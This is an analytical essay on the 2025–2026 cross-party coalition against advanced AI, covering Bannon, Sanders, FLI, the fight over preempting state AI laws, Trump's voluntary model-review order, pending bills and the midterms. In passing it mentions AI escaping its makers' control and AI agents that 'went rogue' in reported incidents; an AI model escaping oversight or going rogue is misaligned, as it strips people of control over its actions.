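FLI regards the range of its supporters as an asset. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Sanders were all "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper added that the new allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. Support from such varied people is good evidence that concern about AI crosses party lines, but weaker evidence that they share a goal, especially since Sanders wants a law and Bannon wants an order from Trump.

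The policy writer Anton Leicht had already argued against a popular movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published the day after the conference opened. He worried mainly that its message would drift. Useful AI policies change with the technology, and a campaign built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would already have been unworkable. But members of a movement often treat a change of demand as betrayal. They also need visible progress, and nobody can observe a fall in extinction risk the way road-safety campaigners can count deaths. Leicht expected the movement to be taken over by labour, environmental and anti-corporate causes, which are easier to rally around.

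This criticism only partly applies to FLI's demand. A prohibition on superintelligence names no model or computing threshold, so it does not go out of date when the technology changes. Leicht thought AI safety had nothing like Britain's campaign to leave the European Union, which succeeded by uniting very different people behind a single demand. The statement FLI released the following month at least makes a single demand. But in *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht wrote that campaigns for a pause, a similar demand, would probably fail and leave AI politics in a much worse state.

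Leicht was more favourable to Bannon. In mid-2025 Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn led popular opposition to a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and 99 senators voted to strike it out. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, also opposed the moratorium but played a much smaller part than Bannon. Leicht thought the opposition succeeded because the senators believed it was spontaneous. He argued that if safety groups had organised the right-wing campaign beforehand, their opponents could have dismissed all of it as manufactured. On this view, conservative anger about AI helps the safety community only as long as the community stays out of it.

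That warning proved accurate for Humans First, which the Center for AI Safety incubated. Accusations of astroturfing seem to have helped push it to become purely conservative in April 2026, with a separate group planned for the left, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds the Center. Allen left over the split. Amy Kremer, who became chair, told the Washington Examiner that the joint organisation "just wasn't going to work" because left and right speak and operate so differently (*From effective altruists to MAGA*). The change did not placate the critics on the right.

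Left and right may still be able to work on the same issue from separate organisations. Humans First co-hosted a protest against a data centre in New Jersey. Beforehand, some progressives wrote to the local organiser, Renee Spaziani, worried that the group stood for white nationalism and harsh immigration enforcement. She went ahead, and more than 30 people of differing politics came. Those who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name. However, they were trying to stop a data centre, which is much easier to agree on than a policy for superintelligence.

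### Ordinary people and their priorities

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Soon afterwards Celia Ford argued, in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that the safety community had spent years talking to itself and left public anger to lobbyists, populists and radicalised individuals. She thought a broad political movement would give that anger a more constructive outlet. Alex McCoy of Humans First told her that the issues that would attract large numbers of people were jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He called these "symptoms" of a few billionaires' unaccountable power, and thought fears of extinction pointed to the same underlying problem.

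According to Ford, Leicht answered that a movement for everyone's grievances would drop the risk of extinction from any law it won. McCoy replied that Congress would act on AI anyway, and that if the community stayed out of politics, its concerns would be left out. A reader also objected to the idea of a shared disease, arguing that an AI could escape its makers' control whether they were few or many, rich or poor, and that job losses are a separate problem. This is a serious problem for McCoy, because a law that broke up the AI companies or compensated workers could satisfy most of his coalition without reducing the danger of losing control of AI.

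There was already some evidence for Leicht's worry on the left. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data-centre construction until Congress passed laws on safety, energy prices and the sharing of AI's gains. Sanders talked at length about extinction when he announced the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez did not. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, called traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition. But he thought populism might be the only way to get those concerns heard, because strong expert proposals had little chance in Washington.

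A commenter on Ford's article, who writes the blog Connor's Scratchpad, feared that her strategy would make AI a partisan issue. The commenter argued that a left-wing movement would not sway a right-wing administration, and thought that permanent dependence on state payments and the threat of extinction could both alarm Trump's supporters if advocates explained them in conservative terms. As a precedent, the commenter cited the large part Trump supporters played in resisting Senator Mike Lee's plan to sell public land. Miller's critics on LessWrong had made the opposite complaint, that liberals might start to defend AI if he presented it as a liberal project. Both warnings are reasons to give each audience its own message, provided that neither message antagonises the other audience. Soares has spoken to both audiences. He gave an interview to *War Room*, and several months later, in February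 2026, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, met Sanders at their offices.

Some EA Forum writers thought the community had hardly tried to build coalitions. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* said that almost no major safety organisation had worked on it, and that only a little over 1,000 people had pledged to join a planned march on Washington. Another post, *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* (2026), said that "ideological discomfort is essential for a broad coalition" and noted that Alexei Navalny had worked with white supremacists against Vladimir Putin. The post attracted no comments, so it is hardly evidence of a shift in opinion. The Navalny example also does little to support its argument, since he died in prison with Putin still in power.

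### Who would enforce the laws?

Spitfire News raised the left's worry about enforcement in March 2026. Democrats might supply the votes for a joint AI law and then have no say in how Trump's officials applied it, even if the allies were sincere and the message stayed clear. The newsletter's main example was the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill whose Republican co-sponsor, Blackburn, had strongly hinted that she wanted it to limit children's access to material about transgender people. She was also Bannon's partner against the moratorium, and a Humans First organiser had praised her national plan for AI.

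The danger depends on how a law is written. Vague duties to protect children or prevent harm give officials wide discretion, while a requirement to test models for specified dangers gives them less. The Pro-Human AI Declaration leaves most of these choices open. The sitting administration enforces federal law no matter who campaigned for it, so if the left refused to work with Bannon, it would lose votes without changing who runs the agencies.

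The objection has more force against an executive order, Bannon's preferred method. Jason Van Beek of FLI also signed the May letter requesting one, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Such an order would let the administration both write and enforce the testing rules, and a later president could withdraw it. Legislation would at least give Democrats some say over the wording.

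## What did the left-right coalition change in AI politics?

In July 2025, opponents on the left and right got the Senate to drop a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. This was the coalition's clearest legislative success, and it came more than three months before Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence. The coalition has achieved less since then. In 2026 the Trump administration adopted some oversight of advanced AI but kept it voluntary, and Congress passed no ban on superintelligence.

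### The fight over state AI laws

The provision would have preempted state laws, meaning that a federal rule would override them. Republicans put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's 2025 tax and spending package, and serious opposition formed only after the House had passed it. Woolf explained in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Republicans could, on paper, pass the package in the Senate without any Democrats. The outcome therefore depended on Republican rebels, who included Senators Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson.

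On the morning before the vote, Mike Davis, a conservative activist and lawyer for Trump, phoned to ask for the first hour of Bannon's show, *War Room*, according to The Verge's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. He used it to urge viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for Big Tech. AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* reported that Davis said he had also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral.

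The two men also reportedly called the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn. She had just agreed on a compromise with Ted Cruz, the provision's main advocate in the Senate, that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. That night she abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

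Blackburn had reasons besides Bannon's calls to change her mind. LawAI, a group that analyses AI law, had found that the compromise might not protect the state laws she cared about, and advocacy groups passed its analysis to Senate leaders. The analysis circulated at about the same time as the calls, so people outside her office can't easily separate their effects. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gave AI safety groups much of the credit.

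Cruz had also made the provision easier to attack by tying the ban to federal grants, which he did to satisfy the Senate's rules on what a budget bill may contain. Opponents warned that states regulating AI could lose their share of $42 billion in broadband money, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* also lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. The final margin overstates the opposition's strength, because Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he saw he had lost.

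Bannon probably made a difference when one senator's decision mattered, but he added pressure to an already large campaign. The vote also showed little about attitudes to superintelligence. Blackburn had been willing to accept a ban on state AI laws as long as it exempted laws protecting children and artists. Transformer therefore called the result more a victory for opponents of the technology industry than for AI safety, and guessed that a ban covering only laws on extreme risks would have passed.

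The administration tried again in November 2025, when its allies sought to put a similar ban in the annual defence bill. UnHerd (2025) described the opposing coalition as stretching from Bannon and Hawley to California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom. That attempt failed too, and in December Trump signed an executive order instead. The order directed officials to list state AI laws for the attorney general to challenge and threatened those states' access to broadband funding, AP reported.

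An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the coalition had preserved some protection for state laws. But Trump could still pursue much of the same policy through lawsuits and grants. The order also exposed a weakness in Bannon's preference for presidential action, since Trump had used that power for the tech right.

### Reviewing models before release

The White House began to reconsider its hands-off policy because of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in software. Anthropic restricted its release in April 2026. By 5 May the administration was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The letter from Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies appeared on 18 May, too late to have started the change.

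The letter asked for much more than officials were planning. It compared advanced AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and Bannon told Curi that "we must have mandatory testing and government approval". Even White House officials who supported testing had backed away from requiring approval. When the economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him.

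The order that Trump planned to sign on 21 May would have let companies submit their models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. But Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg called Trump to object. Sacks feared that voluntary review would become licensing in practice, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Trump postponed the signing while some invited executives were already travelling to the ceremony.

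On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version of the order, which cut the review period to 30 days. Bond and Shivaram (2026) reported in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* that nothing in the order's section on testing authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order explicitly ruled out the main demand in Bannon's letter.

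Pressure from the populist right may have helped save the 30-day version of the executive order after Trump shelved the first one, but the evidence is thin. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, attributed the order to concern about models such as Mythos. The influence of Sacks and the executives is much easier to see, because Trump changed course after their calls.

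Fortune (2026) gave Bannon's side more credit for a remark Trump made to reporters three days later, when he suggested that the public become partners in the AI companies. Sanders had proposed a similar idea days earlier, and *War Room* had repeatedly attacked the companies. But the remark did not set policy, and Fortune also credited Silicon Valley chief executives for it.

The next formal step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September, two weeks after he called fears of catastrophe a hoax. It provides for internal and external reviews, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence'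 executive order and industry accord*. The administration's new name for AI comes from an order Trump also signed on 29 September, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

Bannon does not appear to have commented publicly on the Accord. The companies' commitments are voluntary, which is far from what he asked for in May. At least one conservative outlet was doubtful. The Patriot Post's *Will 'Self-Policing' Be Sufficient for 'Super Intelligence'?* (2026) put quotation marks around the administration's description of the agreement as "morally binding".

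The companies themselves probably did more than the coalition to bring about the Accord. Many of the executives present had called for a slowdown after AI agents went rogue in several prominent incidents, according to PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026). The commitments have since become more specific. In December 2026, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

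### Sanders and Bannon on the same stage

FLI's Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September brought the coalition's left and right together in public. The advertised speakers included Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the head of the National Association of Evangelicals and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Shepard and Birnbaum reported that Bannon spoke right after Sanders and praised him for "a great job of summarizing the risk".

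Sanders and Bannon disagreed much more about remedies, above all on China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home, according to Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. He would allow China "no chips" and "no free ride off American technology".

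Bannon publicly backed Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's proposed halt to new data centre construction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*, which cited The Wall Street Journal.

| Question | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act? | Congress | Trump, by executive action |
| What should happen to advanced AI? | An immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Mandatory testing and government approval; he also signed the call for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence |
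| What should the US do about China? | Negotiate a joint pause | Cut China off from American AI technology |
| Should companies build new data centres? | Not until Congress passes safeguards | Supports Sanders's proposal |

China matters so much because opponents of any American restriction on AI usually object that China would then win the race. Sanders wants to persuade China to stop too, while Bannon wants to deprive it of the means to compete. Washington could in theory combine the two approaches by using chip controls as leverage for a treaty. But Bannon wants the quarantine of China first, and would have little reason to urge Republicans to vote for a bill that left it out. Including it would make Sanders's negotiations harder.

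Bannon also saw less need for a bill because he wanted Trump to act without one. He was right that Congress would not act soon, as the House was about to leave Washington until after the November elections.

### The bills before Congress

The data-centre proposal is the best test of whether Bannon's support brings Republican votes, because he endorsed it by name. Bannon can give such a bill publicity, but he had not brought it any Republican co-sponsors by early September. No other senator had co-sponsored Sanders's bill, and the 14 supporters of the House version were all Democrats, The Jerusalem Post reported.

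Sanders and Casar also planned a bill to ban superintelligence and direct the government to work with other countries to prevent its development worldwide, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their ban goes further than the statement Bannon signed, whose prohibition could end once scientists and the public were satisfied. At the assembly, Sanders said he would introduce the bill the following week. It does not appear to have advanced since, and it was not among the three major proposals for regulating frontier AI described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

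None of those three bills has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Two come from Democrats. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing advanced models. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft and has one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

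Schiff's bill is close to what Bannon and the other signers requested in May, but its main sponsor is a Democrat, which suggests that the agreement among populists outside Congress has not yet led the two parties in Congress to agree. All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, so they avoid the fight over preemption. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

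### What Republican voters want

Republican voters seem to favour more oversight than their representatives do. In a poll of Republican voters that FLI released in May 2026, 79% wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security, Kahn reported.

These figures call for caution because FLI campaigns for such rules, and Kahn's article does not give the sample size or the exact wording of the questions. People also tend to support safety testing when a question mentions no downside, such as slower progress or an advantage for China. The poll did not ask about banning superintelligence.

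It also predates Trump's "hoax" posts in September. No later poll seems to have put the same questions to a similar sample, so it is unclear whether Republicans followed him. An NBC exit poll in November found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. That figure covers voters of all parties and combines AI with data centres, so someone worried about electricity bills could give the same answer as someone worried about extinction. It also doesn't show which policy voters wanted.

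### The November 2026 midterms

AI-focused super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates, had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. Using federal spending records, Gage attributed $27.9 million of this to the tech right and $44.4 million to groups favouring tighter rules. Bannon's wing of the right had no super PAC money in these contests.

The Public First network was the group closest to the cross-party strategy. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit at its centre, and the network supported candidates from both parties. The Democrats it supported won, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener in California, but the Republicans mostly lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the exception. Two other committees, with money from unions, AI workers and Democratic donors, opposed a total of ten candidates, all of whom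 lost.

Democrats who favored caution about AI did better than Republicans who favored it, but party seems to explain this better than AI does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in a wave that also cost Republicans the Senate, and Republicans on the other side of the AI debate did badly as well. Leading the Future, the main tech-right network, lost all three of the competitive general-election races that Gage identifies, with candidates who included the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. In one Florida district, the network's candidate, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, beat a Republican whom the safety network supported.

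All ten targets lost, but most were Republicans, so a Democratic wave may explain most of the defeats. It cannot explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez of California, a Democrat, but one race is little evidence of the money's effect.

Bannon had predicted that Trump's support for AI would hurt the party. After the election, he told The New York Times that voters had punished Republicans for failing to pursue a "populist, nationalist agenda", according to Raw Story's *'Strap in': Trump's longtime ally predicts all-out GOP war after midterm wipeout* (2026). That explanation fits Bannon's own populist politics. Vance instead blamed the war with Iran, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed to the higher prices it had caused. Any of these could have cost Republicans votes even if AI had never become an issue.

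### Why data centres are different

The votes on data centres are easier to separate from the Democratic wave, because voters were judging projects rather than parties. Communities in ten states held 41 local ballot measures on data centres, almost 20 of them in Ohio, and the industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Higher Democratic turnout could have widened some margins, but it is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result. However, the places that held votes were probably not typical, since residents have more reason to demand a vote where a project is already unpopular.

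Politicians had noticed public opposition to data centres before the election. Advertisements criticising data centres had appeared in more than 70 congressional races since 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis cited by The Jerusalem Post. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had promoted the industry but then moved to pause or restrict some projects. Abbott did so even though Trump had just written that communities opposing data centres would end up "backwards and poor".

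Left and right share this cause, but much of its strength comes from local worries about electricity, water and land, which Bannon publicised but did not create. People can vote against a data centre without opposing superintelligence. A resident may be happy for the company to build in another county, or may use AI every day but object to higher bills. If a blocked project moves elsewhere, the company can train the same model there. A superintelligence ban, by contrast, could stop the most dangerous research while letting ordinary data centres expand.
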